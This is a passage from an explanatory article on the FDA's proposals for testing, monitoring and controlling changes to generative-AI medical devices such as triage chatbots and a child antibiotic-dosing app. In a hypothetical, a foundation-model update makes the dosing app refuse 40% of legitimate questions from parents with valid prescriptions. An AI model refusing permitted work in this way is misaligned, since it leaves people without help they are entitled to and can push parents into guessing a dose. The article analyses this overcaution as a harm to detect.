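Lenz doubts that new names will help. Many products combine a generative function with conventional ones, and their manufacturers have to document all the testing in one quality system. A company could benchmark one part of a product and verify another without knowing whether the FDA expects different records for each.

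Her description of the methods is accurate. A team that checks whether its device converts pounds to kilograms correctly is doing verification, whatever the FDA calls it. The best reply is that ordinary verification measures each product against its own manufacturer's specification. One company might require its chatbot to recognise a heart attack within two messages and another within ten, and both products could pass. A common list of elements would require both companies to address heart attack recognition, and a common test with a shared pass mark would hold them to the same standard.

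This also partly answers Lenz's other complaint, that advice on specifications is missing. The ten elements set out what a manufacturer's specification should cover, but not how many missed emergencies are acceptable, so someone still has to choose that number.

The value of the approach therefore depends on how much of the testing is shared. If most manufacturers could rely on tests they wrote for their own devices, each would again be checking its product against its own specification, and Lenz would be right.

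## How much proof should come before sale, and how much after?

Even with a shared test and a shared pass mark, a good score would not guarantee that a device works with patients. According to Innolitics, the FDA concedes in the discussion paper that benchmarks may leave doubt about how a device will perform in actual care. The agency would therefore add clinical confirmation, which Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* likens to a doctor's supervised practice. In question 18, the FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale if manufacturers monitored their devices more closely afterwards. Whether it should depends on how much a manufacturer can find out before sale.

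### Five forms of clinical confirmation

The FDA lists five methods for evaluating a device, which Innolitics ranks by their rigour and by how much they expose patients to the device. Riskier devices would need more rigorous methods, though the agency says a manufacturer "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case." For example, each method can find some problems and miss others in a chatbot that tells people with chest pain whether to call an ambulance.

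In a retrospective evaluation, the manufacturer runs the chatbot on real inputs from past patients, such as messages that people with chest pain sent to a clinic last year. This is quick, and nobody receives the chatbot's advice. The hospital also knows which of those patients were having a heart attack. The manufacturer can collect rare cases deliberately, and the FDA would let it add synthetic ones where real data are scarce. But an old record covers only what somebody asked about at the time. If the chatbot asks about jaw pain and the nurse did not, the record won't contain the answer. Notes a doctor has already tidied are also easier to interpret than a frightened person's own words.

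Shadow deployment means running the chatbot in a live service while hiding its output from staff and patients. The manufacturer records what the chatbot would have advised and compares that with what the clinicians did. This can expose problems that tests on old data miss, such as test results that arrive late or a records system that leaves out a patient's medicines. It cannot show how staff or patients would respond to the advice, because they don't see it.

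Shadow deployment also suits some devices better than others. A tool that drafts chest X-ray reports can run with its output hidden almost as it would in normal use, since the image is the same whether or not anyone reads the draft. A chatbot's questions normally affect what the patient says next, but a hidden chatbot can only react to a conversation the patient is having with someone else. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked the FDA for examples of when shadow deployment would produce evidence reliable enough to support a review, and this difference would be a good place to start. Manufacturers would also need a rule for when the hidden output identifies a heart attack that staff have missed, because ignoring it could let the patient die, while acting on it would change the care that the study was meant to leave alone.

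Standardised patients are trained actors who play the same case the same way each time. An actor can complain of indigestion and mention jaw pain only if the chatbot asks. This tests the chatbot's questioning, which old records and hidden outputs largely do not. Actors can also present emergencies without putting anyone in danger. But an actor who has learned the case from a good script may not leave out important details the way members of the public did when they described their symptoms to a language model in the Oxford trial. The method is also slow, since 3,000 conversations of 15 minutes each would take 750 hours.

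In clinician adjudication, doctors judge the device's output on real cases. The manufacturer can blind them to whether an answer came from the device or a colleague. Without blinding, their opinion of AI may raise or lower the grades they give. Doctors can notice a dangerous omission in otherwise sensible advice, which a fixed answer key may not cover. But they disagree with one another, and a fluent answer can win them over. They also judge only the answer, so they cannot tell whether the patient understood it.

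A prospective study enrols patients, lets them use the device and tracks what happens to them. Some prospective studies are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the device, so a difference between the groups is probably due to the device. A prospective study is the only one of the five that can show whether people follow the advice and end up better off. It is slow and expensive, and it measures the version in use at the time. If one in 20 people with chest pain needed urgent care, a study of 1,000 would include only about 50 emergencies.

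The five methods do not form a strict ranking. Conversations with actors involve no patients, yet they rank above shadow deployment, which takes place in a working clinic. Adjudication is a way of grading answers, so a manufacturer could apply it to old records, to hidden outputs or within a trial. Combining methods with different weaknesses would often be better than aiming for a particular rank. For example, the chatbot's maker could measure missed heart attacks using old records, then run a modest prospective study to see whether the public understands the replies.

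Lenz considers all five methods reasonable and notes that each has precedents with other types of device. According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is asking how manufacturers should choose among them and justify the choice.

### Compared with whom?

Many answers to a medical question are acceptable, so a manufacturer needs something to compare its device with. Innolitics quotes two possibilities from the discussion paper: "a panel of qualified clinicians whose consensus reflects the applicable standard of care" and "a median clinician in practice."

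Whether a device passes can depend on whether it is compared with the median doctor or with a panel of specialists. Suppose 21 doctors each assess the same 100 patients, alone and at their usual speed, and a panel of specialists then agrees on the best advice for each patient. The doctors match the panel in 70 to 96 cases, with a median of 85. A chatbot that matches the panel in 88 cases has beaten the median doctor, but it has also given 12 patients advice that the panel rejects.

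The argument for comparing a device with the median clinician is that patients see individual doctors, not panels. If a device had to match the panel almost every time, it would have to outperform most of the doctors it might assist, and the FDA could keep a useful product off the market.

A total of 88 or 85 counts all disagreements equally. The median doctor's 15 disagreements with the panel might all be needless referrals, while the chatbot's 12 might include three missed heart attacks. A manufacturer that measures its device against the median clinician should therefore report the most dangerous errors separately and compare those with the doctors'.

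A standard based on the median clinician would also have to specify which clinicians, since the median family doctor and the median cardiologist would set different standards for advice on chest pain. The fairest comparison is with whatever the product's intended use suggests it will replace. For a person at home at two in the morning, that may be a web search or going back to bed, so a product that falls short of both doctors could still be an improvement. But a company that sells its chatbot as a replacement for a visit to the doctor should have to compare it with the doctor.

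### How many cases are enough?

The FDA concedes that some of these studies "may not be powered around traditional effectiveness endpoints." A study is powered for an endpoint, such as deaths, if it includes enough people to detect a difference large enough to matter. The agency asks in question 12 how manufacturers should set sample sizes instead. Lenz expects this to be the hard part, as it is with other devices.

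Rare, severe errors are the hardest to measure. If a chatbot handles 300 independent emergencies and misses none, the study still cannot rule out that it misses one in every hundred. A chatbot with that miss rate would have about a 5% chance of missing none of the 300, so the 95% upper bound on the miss rate is about 1%. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 cases with no misses.

| Emergencies handled without a miss | 95% upper bound on the miss rate | People to recruit if one in 20 has an emergency |
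|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 600 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 6,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 60,000 |

The right-hand column matters because a study can measure missed emergencies only among people who have emergencies. In a study of 6,000 people, that is only 300 people.

The cases must also be independent. If a manufacturer writes 30 emergency scenarios and runs each one ten times, the 300 conversations may provide little more information than 30 would, because a chatbot that handles a scenario correctly once will usually do so again. The upper bound on the failure rate would then be closer to 10% than to 1%.

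Requiring zero misses in 3,000 emergencies would also reject many good devices. A chatbot with a true miss rate of 0.05%, half the permitted 0.1%, would have only a 22% chance of passing. To raise that chance to about 80%, the FDA would have to allow up to 12 misses in a test of 20,000 emergencies, and few companies could find that many patients for a prospective study.

Hospital records might contain 20,000 past emergencies, enough for a large retrospective evaluation, but the chatbot would be responding to records rather than patients. That makes the test unrealistic, and a manufacturer can get only a few realistic cases. Using a language model as judge, which Innolitics also favours here, would make grading thousands of answers much cheaper, but it would not provide more emergency patients, who are the scarce resource in testing for missed emergencies. A study of practical size can therefore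 rule out common failures before sale, but not rare ones.

### The trade in question 18

Innolitics considers the FDA's question about premarket uncertainty the most important sentence in the discussion paper and told companies to answer that one if they answered only one. In November 2024, it had urged the agency's advisers to accept less proof before sale in exchange for more monitoring afterward. It argues that a study before sale covers one version of the model and one group of patients, months before launch, while monitoring continues for as long as the product is on the market and can catch failures that nobody predicted.

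The consultancy Innolitics also argues that a company must pay for a premarket study before it has earned anything, which can bankrupt it, but can pay for ongoing monitoring out of sales. Innolitics, whose own clients would benefit, concludes that trading premarket study for monitoring would save manufacturers time and money and give the FDA more evidence.

The claim that more evidence can be collected after sale is right about the quantity. If a chatbot had a million conversations a month and one in 20 involved an emergency, it would handle 50,000 emergencies in its first month, more than any premarket study could include. But people would discover the chatbot's errors by encountering them in those conversations.

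| True miss rate | Chance that a study of 300 emergencies includes a miss | Emergencies missed in the first month of sales |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 500 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 50 |
| 0.01% | 3% | 5 |

If the chatbot misses 1% of emergencies, skipping the study would be a terrible mistake, because the study would almost certainly have revealed the problem with only about three misses, and with doctors standing by. If the chatbot misses 0.01%, the study would probably have found nothing, and the FDA would lose little by letting the manufacturer look for such errors after launch. Waiting until after launch to look for errors is therefore reasonable when they are too rare for a practical study to detect or do little harm, but not when they are both severe and common enough for a few hundred cases to reveal.

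Innolitics also says that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product even if not required to. If so, the FDA would be giving up premarket evidence in return for monitoring it would have got anyway. It would gain extra monitoring only from less serious manufacturers, who are the most likely to neglect it once their products are on sale. A company also has more to lose by finding a fault in a device once it is earning money from it.

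Patients in a premarket study know they are taking part in research, and doctors can step in when something goes wrong. Customers may not know that a product is new or that the FDA accepted less evidence for it. Dan Noyes, a healthcare AI strategist who lives with a chronic illness, told the FDA in 2025 that for patients "approval is not the finish line — it is the starting line," MedTech Dive reported. He said this before the FDA raised the idea of accepting less proof before sale in exchange for more afterwards. His remark supports better monitoring, but a company could not fairly quote it to justify weaker proof beforehand. He also asked that patients be able to see how AI contributes to decisions about their care and when a model changes. Both disclosures would matter more under such a trade.

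In December 2025 the AHA, which represents hospitals, proposed a narrower exchange in which manufacturers would submit detailed monitoring plans and could then cover more uses with fewer applications. More than 96% of AI-enabled devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, and a manufacturer may have to file several applications to cover several uses of the same technology. The association thought its proposal would bring safe tools to patients sooner and reduce fees, which it says manufacturers often pass on in their prices. The proposal would reduce repeated paperwork, but a new use can bring new errors, so the FDA would still need evidence for each use.

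The trade already appears in FDA guidance on benefit and risk. As Lenz noted on the FDA Law Blog, the agency says there that data collected after sale may allow it to authorise a device despite remaining questions about effectiveness. In her experience, however, the FDA has "in reality, been reluctant to adopt this trade-off." She added that if the agency made the trade for generative AI, it might do the same for other types of device.

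That is one practitioner's experience and not a count of decisions, but it should make companies cautious about planning a launch around question 18. The reluctance is understandable, because removing a product that patients already use is harder than delaying one they have never had. The guidance she cites concerns effectiveness, and a device that simply fails to help is easier to tolerate while data are being collected than one that does harm. For a device that gives advice, ineffectiveness and harm are hard to separate, because a chatbot that fails to recognise a heart attack is both ineffective and dangerous.

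A limit on the number of early users would make the trade safer. If the chatbot could hold only 20,000 conversations in the first month, about 1,000 of them would involve emergencies. Even a 1% miss rate would then mean about ten missed emergencies instead of 500, and the manufacturer could expand the service as results came in. The limit would delay some of the income that makes the trade attractive to companies, but they would still start earning sooner than if they had to finish a large study first.

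### What monitoring would catch, and what it would miss

The value of trading some proof before sale for monitoring afterward depends on whether the monitoring finds errors. The discussion paper describes three monitoring methods, and the FDA asks in question 20 whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of this monitoring.

The manufacturer could repeat the benchmark at intervals and compare the scores with the thresholds the device met before sale. Innolitics has suggested doing this every night. If a change to the model made the chatbot confuse pounds with kilograms, a nightly run could reveal the error by morning. But a fixed test doesn't reflect changes in who uses the device. If a chatbot that began in English-speaking clinics became popular with people who write in Spanish, its score on an English test would stay the same. A manufacturer that reruns the same test and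 fixes each failure may also end up with a device that is good mainly at that test.

At the 2024 advisory meeting, Innolitics proposed a partial remedy. A powerful language model would write new test cases for each site, and every night the manufacturer would compare the device's answers with automatically generated correct answers. The test would keep including new cases, but they would be only as realistic as the model's representation of the site's patients.

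Independent clinicians could also review a sample of real inputs and outputs, including the spelling mistakes, half-finished stories and odd requests that no test writer invented. But a random sample would again contain few missed emergencies. If clinicians read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations a month, about 50 would be emergencies. If the chatbot missed 1% of emergencies, they would find a missed one every two months on average, and if it missed 0.1%, every 20 months. A better sample would include more of the conversations in which a patient mentioned a warning sign and the chatbot did not advise urgent care.

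Drift monitoring tracks changes in what goes into the device and what comes out. Suppose the chatbot normally tells 6% of users to call an ambulance, and over three weeks the figure falls to 4%. The manufacturer would know quickly and cheaply that something had changed, but not what. The chatbot might be missing emergencies, or younger and healthier people might have started using it. Drift monitoring also cannot detect an error that has been there from the beginning, such as missing 1% of heart attacks, because the error produces no change.

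An automated supervisor, a second AI system that checks the first, could read every conversation. Suppose it reviews a million conversations in a month, and the first system missed an emergency in 500 of them. If the supervisor catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will produce about 10,450 alerts, of which 450 are real. Doctors would have to read about 23 flagged conversations to find each missed emergency. At five minutes per conversation, reviewing the alerts would keep five or six doctors busy full time, which is far less work than reading all million conversations.

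The supervisor could still make the same mistakes as the device, for the same reasons that an automated judge could in benchmarking. If it could also block a dangerous answer before the patient saw it, rather than only report it, it would be a safeguard within the product, and the manufacturer should test the supervisor and the device together before sale.

Even a perfect review of the conversations may not show what happened to the users afterward. If the chatbot tells a man that his chest pain is probably muscular and he closes the app, the conversation looks the same whether he recovers or dies that night. To find out, the manufacturer would need to message him the next day or, with permission, obtain his hospital or insurance records. Without this information, the 50,000 emergencies of the first month can't be used as evidence, because nobody knows which conversations involved them.

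The FDA's existing reporting system was not designed to collect evidence about AI devices after they are sold. According to the American Hospital Association, manufacturers can classify a report as a malfunction, an injury or a death, with no details about risks specific to AI. The association suggested adding fields for the stability of the algorithm and for differences between the patients in the training data and those the device serves. Even with those fields, someone must connect the harm to the device before filing a report, and a family may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

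A device's mistakes can harm patients without causing an obvious injury. Andrea Downing of the Light Collective, a patients' rights group for health technology, told the FDA in 2025 that patients experience these mistakes as extra visits, extra tests, confusion and distress, MedTech Dive reported. She wanted evaluations to count these burdens, which traditional measures rarely include. The burdens are common enough that a manufacturer could measure them with a short survey, without waiting for thousands of emergencies.

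### Who should monitor, and who should pay?

Arnold & Porter reported that the FDA asks in its discussion paper how to divide monitoring among manufacturers, clinicians, healthcare institutions, professional societies and standards bodies. Many of these groups had already taken positions in the late 2025 comment round on the everyday performance of AI devices in general.

Patients asked for stronger and more open reporting, while device manufacturers opposed new requirements. AdvaMed thought the existing quality rules were enough, and the Medical Device Manufacturers Association listed its members' existing duties under those rules, including collecting feedback, handling complaints and dealing with faulty products, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Endoscope maker Olympus said manufacturers already study device logs and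 complaints.

These duties would still leave gaps for a generative device. Lenz points out that the current quality regulation ties new verification after release to design changes. A generative device may change continuously, or its performance may drift without any distinct modification, so she thinks the FDA may need to update the regulation. Complaints are a weak substitute because they depend on somebody noticing the error, and a patient who follows bad advice and becomes ill may blame the illness rather than the advice.

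The Medical Device Manufacturers Association also argued that locked models, which do not change by themselves, may carry lower risk and need no monitoring after sale, MedTech Dive reported. Locking a model removes one cause of drift, but the patients, the scanners or the way people phrase their questions can still change. Locked models can therefore be monitored more lightly, but they still need some monitoring.

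The Health Innovation Alliance, whose members include patient advocates and healthcare providers, also wanted the FDA to rely on its existing tools. But it accepted mandatory studies after sale for high-risk devices, with lighter oversight for low-risk ones, RAPS reported. Such a rule would fit the FDA's grid and spare most manufacturers of simple products from having to run these studies.

Hospitals and doctors agreed with patients that AI devices need monitoring but wanted manufacturers to do it. The AHA wrote that developers must be responsible for the continuing integrity of the tools they sell, since hospitals cannot easily find flaws in a model whose workings they cannot see. It warned that rural hospitals and others that serve poorer communities may lack the staff to do this monitoring, and said many have not adopted AI tools for this reason. The American College of Surgeons took a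 similar view, and provider groups made a similar demand about generative devices in the autumn of 2026.

Small hospitals have a statistical reason for their view as well as a financial one. A hospital that uses the chatbot for 200 emergencies a year would need 18 months without a miss to show that the miss rate is below about 1%, and by then the model might have changed. The manufacturer can pool results from every site and knows when it has changed the product.

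The manufacturer usually doesn't know what happened to the patient, but the hospital often does. If manufacturers did all the work, they would be studying conversations without knowing the outcomes. It would be better to make manufacturers responsible for running the monitoring and analysing the results, and to ask hospitals to supply outcomes in a standard form for the devices they use. In January 2025, the American College of Radiology wanted checks at individual sites. On 19 October 2026, it replied to the discussion paper, urging the FDA to use "clinical monitoring" alongside risk controls suited to the context, according to Targeted News Service.

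Hospitals may end up paying for monitoring even if manufacturers do it. The AHA says manufacturers often pass application fees on to their customers, and if so, they will probably pass on the cost of monitoring too. Hospitals would still gain from having the manufacturer do it, because customers would share the cost of one system instead of each building their own. Grants, which the AHA asked federal agencies to consider, could help small hospitals with the remaining cost.

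The government has begun to pay for some monitoring itself. On 3 December 2026, ECRI (2026), a nonprofit that tests medical devices, announced an FDA contract to build a surveillance system for AI-enabled devices. ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse 12 months of data on how devices perform there, and publish the results through an online tool that other hospitals can use to document performance. It will also test selected devices in its laboratory.

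The contract addresses part of the hospitals' complaint, since ECRI will define common measures and pool data from many sites. ECRI is also an evaluator with no device of its own to sell. But it will work through hospitals, and their data may never include chatbots that patients use at home. The manufacturer may be the only organisation that can see those conversations.

### What should trigger withdrawal?

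Monitoring protects patients only if somebody acts on the results. The AHA asked for standards that include "thresholds for further evaluation" and a duty to tell users about a device's continuing performance. Such a threshold would trigger an investigation but would not determine when a manufacturer must restrict a device or take it off the market.

If the FDA accepted less proof before sale, it would make sense to settle those limits before launch. After launch, the manufacturer would have customers and income to protect, and almost any bad result would have a possible innocent explanation. Some would in fact be due to chance. A chatbot with an acceptable miss rate of 0.1% would miss an average of three emergencies in 3,000, but it would miss five or more about 18% of the time. It would miss eight or more only about 1% of the time, so eight would be a reasonable point at which to assume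 that something is wrong.

Even that limit would produce false alarms. If the manufacturer checked a new set of 3,000 emergencies every month, a device that met the standard would cross the limit at least once in about 13% of years. Permanent withdrawal would be too severe after a single crossing. The manufacturer could first stop the chatbot from advising on chest pain, send those users to a nurse and investigate, while the rest of the product kept working. If a recent change was the cause, the manufacturer could restore the previous version.

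Some errors should also prompt action after a single case. If the chatbot told one parent to give a child ten times the correct dose, the manufacturer should suspend dosing advice that day, without waiting for seven more cases. Full withdrawal would be justified if the manufacturer could not find the cause or if the fault returned after a repair. The device should also be withdrawn if the manufacturer stopped collecting the data, since the FDA would have relied on that monitoring when it allowed the device onto the market.

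## Who answers for a model that another company made and can change?

A manufacturer can undo a bad update only if it can still get the version that came before. When the device runs on another company's foundation model, that company may already have replaced the previous version.

### Who controls each part

*FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), an article from the health law firm Hall Render, lists the parts of a generative AI device that may change over time. The table applies that list to an imaginary app that tells parents how many millilitres of a prescribed antibiotic to give a child.

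| Layer | Its job in the dosing app | Who usually controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | Interprets the parent's question and writes the reply | The model's developer |
| Instructions (prompts) | Restrict the model to the child's prescription | The manufacturer |
| Retrieved documents | Supply the drug's strength and dose limits | The manufacturer, though a publisher may write them |
| Orchestration logic | Determines when to look something up or run a calculation | The manufacturer |
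| Filters (guardrails) | Block replies that contain an implausible dose | The manufacturer, and often the developer too |
| Interface | Collects the child's weight and shows the answer | The manufacturer |

Hall Render notes that a foundation model may affect what the device refuses to answer, how it formats its replies and how versions are controlled. For example, if the manufacturer's filter checks doses by looking for a number followed by "ml", and the developer's updated model starts writing "millilitres", the filter may stop checking doses while every reply still looks normal to parents.

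### An update at two in the morning

Suppose the app receives 5,000 dosing questions a day, spread evenly, and refuses about 2% of them, mostly because a parent has entered an impossible weight. At 2 a.m. on a Tuesday, the developer updates its model to make it more cautious about medicine. The app now refuses 40% of dosing questions and tells parents to ask a pharmacist. Many of these parents have a valid prescription.

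Nothing has crashed, and the developer sees normal traffic. The extra caution may be an improvement for most of its other customers. Parents may assume the app has always worked this way, and the hospital that recommended it finds out about the change when some parents phone.

The manufacturer is in the best position to notice the change, but only if it monitors the app. If it tests the app every midnight, a change at 2 a.m. will go unnoticed for 22 hours, and by then the app will have refused about 1,800 questions instead of the usual 90 or so. An alarm that went off at ten refusals in a batch of 100 questions would catch the change within an hour. At the old refusal rate, it would give a false alarm only about once every year and a half.

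A refusal can be dangerous, because a parent with a sick child and no open pharmacy may guess the dose. The manufacturer has to act, because it is responsible for the finished device. It could return to the previous version of the model if the developer still offers it, or suspend dosing advice and show parents a nurse's phone number. It could also rewrite its instructions to the model so that the app answers again. This is quick but risky, because an instruction strong enough to stop the new refusals might also make the app answer a parent who types 440 pounds instead of 44 as the child's weight.

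How much the manufacturer must retest depends on the repair. If the manufacturer restores the exact version it tested before, a short check may be enough. If it keeps the new model, it should repeat the whole benchmark, because the model may have changed in ways other than the refusals it noticed.

A new version of the model can introduce a problem without changing the total score. Suppose the old and new versions each answer 1,980 of 2,000 test questions correctly. The new version may have fixed 15 of the old one's 20 mistakes and made 15 new ones. If 12 of the new mistakes involve the same antibiotic, the app has become more dangerous for children who take it, at the same 99% score. The manufacturer needs to compare the two versions answer by answer. It should also check again that parents understand the replies if the new model words them differently.

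### Why the present rules fit badly

A manufacturer whose device has 510(k) clearance needs a new clearance before making a change that could significantly affect the device's safety or effectiveness. It can make smaller changes without a new clearance if it tests them where necessary and records its reasoning in its quality system, the procedures it must follow for designing, making and correcting its products.

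A predetermined change control plan is a compromise. In its guidance on these plans for AI devices, the FDA (2024) asks for a description of the intended changes, a protocol for testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The dosing app's plan might allow the manufacturer to adopt a newer model from the same developer. The protocol would set out the 2,000 questions, the pass marks and what happens if the model fails. The assessment would cover risks such as new refusals or mistakes with units.

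According to Arnold & Porter, the FDA is considering options for device changes that range from recording them in the quality system to requiring authorisation before the manufacturer makes them. Question 22 concerns which changes could stay inside the quality system. It would be better to judge a change by how it could affect the device's answers than by the size of the edit, since one sentence added to the app's instructions could alter thousands of answers, while a complete redesign of its colours might alter none. However, the manufacturer would often have to run much of the benchmark to find out the effect.

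All of these routes assume that the manufacturer plans a change, tests it and then releases it. In the overnight case, parents were using the new model before the manufacturer knew it existed. The quality rules did not trigger new verification either, because the manufacturer had made no design change. In question 24, the FDA asks how manufacturers should detect and evaluate changes that a model's developer makes.

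A change control plan does not easily cover changes that another company makes to the model. Crowell & Moring points out that the manufacturer must submit the plan with its initial application, when the developer's next model may not exist yet. Hall Render adds that changes to generative systems may be hard to specify in advance.

The FDA used to distinguish "locked" algorithms from "adaptive" ones, which change as they learn. Mondaq notes that the discussion paper does not mention this distinction. A model on another company's servers fits neither category well, because it may change without the manufacturer's consent even if it learns nothing from the app's users. Continuous learning is a separate problem, and Helsedirektoratet, Norway's health directorate, reported that as of November 2024 the FDA had not approved any device that used it.

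In 2024, Innolitics told the FDA's advisers that a change control plan was a way of "getting your tests pre-approved". On that view, the plan could set the tests any new model must pass without describing the model, so it could cover a model that nobody has built yet.

The plan's weakness is that the FDA would agree to a future model based on tests for known problems. A newer model might also do things the old one could not, such as diagnosing an infection from a parent's description, which would take the app beyond its intended use. This kind of plan is easier to defend for a narrow product. UpDoc's plan, for instance, requires the insulin calculator's dosing logic to stay deterministic after any change.

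### Fixed versions, notice and automatic tests

The most useful remedy is version pinning, in which the developer keeps supplying one exact version of the model until the manufacturer chooses to switch. The manufacturer can test the next version while patients continue to use the old one, and switch only if the new one passes. The developer's update then reaches patients only when the manufacturer decides to adopt it, and the existing rules were written for changes made that way.

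Innolitics advises companies to negotiate now for fixed model versions and notice of changes, and Covington reports that the FDA wants views on both contractual and technical controls. The contract also has to cover the model developer's filters and standing instructions, because a change to either could make the app start refusing questions even if the model stays the same.

Developers eventually retire old versions, so it matters how much notice they give. Suppose the manufacturer needs six weeks to test the replacement and then finds that the change requires a new 510(k). The FDA aims to decide those within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the manufacturer. The whole process would take more than four months, so 30 days' notice would force the manufacturer to either switch the app off or release a change without clearance. Urgent security repairs need an exception that lets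 the developer act immediately and tell its customers the same day.

Device law already contains a version of this remedy. Since February 2026, the FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485. Where applicable, it requires a manufacturer to have a supplier's written agreement to give notice before changing a purchased product in a way that affects the agreed requirements. The manufacturer is responsible for getting that agreement, but a small company may have little influence over a developer with millions of other customers.

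Automatic tests are still necessary because a developer may break its promise or change something by accident. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether a nightly test would be enough to show that a model on a cloud company's servers had stayed stable. The overnight case suggests that a nightly test alone would not be enough. A full nightly test can find a subtle change in dosing, but a refusal alarm detects sooner that the app has suddenly stopped answering.

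A manufacturer can also use the model for fewer tasks. If the manufacturer's own code calculates the dose, as in UpDoc's design, an update to the model cannot change the arithmetic, though it can still change how the app interprets a question. Or the manufacturer can download a model, if the developer permits it, and run the copy on its own servers. Nobody else could then update that copy, but the manufacturer would have to find and fix its security flaws.

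Notice and testing don't help if the developer withdraws the model. The Legal 500's *What Investors Should Be Asking Before They Fund An AI-Enabled Medtech Company* (2026) advises investors to ask whether a supplier can discontinue a model, restrict its use in healthcare or cut off access, and whether the company has a workable fallback. Another developer's model is a fallback only if the manufacturer has already tested the whole app on it and knows what permission switching would require. This preparation is expensive for a start-up, but a hospital that depends on the product has good reason to ask for it.

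### A confidential file on the model

Keeping a model's version fixed prevents unexpected changes but does not give the FDA information about how the model was made or where it tends to fail. The agency suggests collecting that information in a foundation model device master file, using an existing programme that lets suppliers give the FDA confidential information that other companies' applications rely on. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared this to the arrangement for drugs. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its recipe to the drug manufacturers that use them, but the FDA needs to know what is in the capsule.

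The developer of a foundation model, or a company that provides access to one, would choose whether to submit a file. It could then authorise particular device manufacturers to refer to the file in their own applications. FDA reviewers could read it without the developer having to publish it or show it to each manufacturer. According to Hall Render, the contents could include:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
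- the uses it supports, and its known limitations and failures
- its results on health benchmarks and for different groups of patients
- its safeguards
- the developer's commitments about updates, and whether audit logs are available.

If twenty manufacturers built devices on the same model, the developer could answer the FDA's questions about it once instead of twenty times.

The file would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each manufacturer would still have to show independently that its own device is safe and effective. This is because the same model could be used in both the dosing app and a tool that summarises records for doctors, with different instructions, users and consequences if it made a mistake. A file might show that the model converts pounds to kilograms reliably, but not that the app's interface makes clear which unit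 a parent should enter.

Secrecy could also keep manufacturers from learning about failures they need to guard against. If the file shows that the model often confuses two similarly named antibiotics, the reviewer would know, but the manufacturer, which has to write the filter that catches the mistake, might not. The developer could disclose failures and safety limits to every manufacturer that uses the model, and share its architecture and training methods only with the FDA. A list of known failures is less likely to help a competitor copy the model than a description of how the developer trained it.

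The FDA doubts that enough developers would take part. In question 25, as quoted by Innolitics, the agency acknowledges that they may have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. The doubt is reasonable because medical devices are likely to be a small market for a general-purpose model, and a detailed account of its training data could expose the developer to copyright claims if it leaked. A file listing known failures might also be used as evidence in a lawsuit over a patient's injury.

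Innolitics thinks model developers could attract device manufacturers by publishing the information the FDA needs in their model cards, the documents that describe a model's abilities and limits. This incentive would work best if manufacturers could easily switch to a competitor that publishes more. The FDA could strengthen it by asking for less testing of devices whose model has a file, but it would then be treating the file as partial proof of safety. A more cautious reward would be to review questions about the model faster while still requiring the same tests of the finished device.

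### What the commenters and others want

Several interested groups stated their views before the discussion paper appeared, so they were not answering questions 22, 24 and 25. The ISO 13485 rule on notice from suppliers supports AdvaMed's view that the existing quality rules are enough. The overnight case weakens that view, because the rule gives a manufacturer no way to make an unwilling developer agree to give notice.

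The hospitals were less satisfied with existing rules. The American Hospital Association wrote in December 2025 that the challenges of AI devices, including drift and hallucinations, "are not yet fully accounted for in existing medical device frameworks", as 24x7 reported. The provider groups demanded that developers be accountable, which would move responsibility away from hospitals and doctors, but "developer" can mean either the company that sells the device or the one that trained the model. A hospital would probably prefer to deal with one accountable company and let the two companies decide who pays.

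Technology companies want to avoid new mandates. In its November 2025 letter, the CTA acknowledged that few established protocols cover who should monitor generative tools after hospitals begin using them, and how. It proposed partnerships between the FDA, technology developers and healthcare organisations. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce represents both device manufacturers and foundation model developers, and a rule requiring developers to give six months' notice would help the manufacturers but burden the developers.

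Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but in her experience "that's not always happening". She thought hospitals also had a duty to vet the tools and use them responsibly. Kayla Cristales of Haynes Boone expected the FDA to depend heavily on companies to report how their devices evolve. If a model's developer changes it without notice, the device maker may not know there is a change to report.

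Doctors want more disclosure than they would get under the FDA's idea of a confidential file, which would leave some of the information with the agency alone. At a 2025 American Medical Association panel, one speaker called for mandatory transparency so that physicians know exactly what clinical AI can and cannot do, Medical Economics reported. Another described disclosure as a "layer cake" that starts with AI developers and extends through health systems and clinicians to patients.

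The FDA can keep an unsafe device off the market, but courts usually decide who compensates an injured patient, often under state law. In 2025 the AMA supported apportioning liability appropriately and limiting doctors' share of it when an AI system makes an error or performs badly. A proposal to license clinical AI, summarised by Medical Dialogues, would hold the supervising clinician and the institution liable for restricted or high-risk functions. Developers would be responsible, including for malpractice, when a model acts with some autonomy in lower-risk work.

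That division would not settle who is liable in the overnight case. If a parent guessed the dose after a refusal and the child came to harm, the developer would be liable because no clinician was supervising. The family would still have to establish whether "the developer" meant the manufacturer, which released an app that depended on a changeable model, or its supplier, which changed the model. The contract between the two companies could say who bears the cost, but a small manufacturer might have to accept terms that make it bear most of it.

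### Should the model's developer have duties of its own?

The case for holding the manufacturer fully responsible is that it chose the model and decided what to use it for. It can test the complete device, while the model's developer may not know that anyone is using the model to dose antibiotics. Patients and regulators also have one company to pursue, and that company cannot avoid responsibility by blaming its supplier. The FDA's position already follows this reasoning. According to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026), the agency wants the manufacturer to consider how to monitor its device "and the underlying foundation model as applicable".

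Critics can reply that penalising the manufacturer after the event will not prevent the harm, because the manufacturer cannot inspect the training data or postpone an update. A good answer is that it can choose a supplier that offers fixed versions. If the FDA refused to authorise high-risk devices built on models that can change without notice, every manufacturer of such devices would have to ask for fixed versions, and developers that wanted their business would have to offer them. This would work only if enough developers wanted the business.

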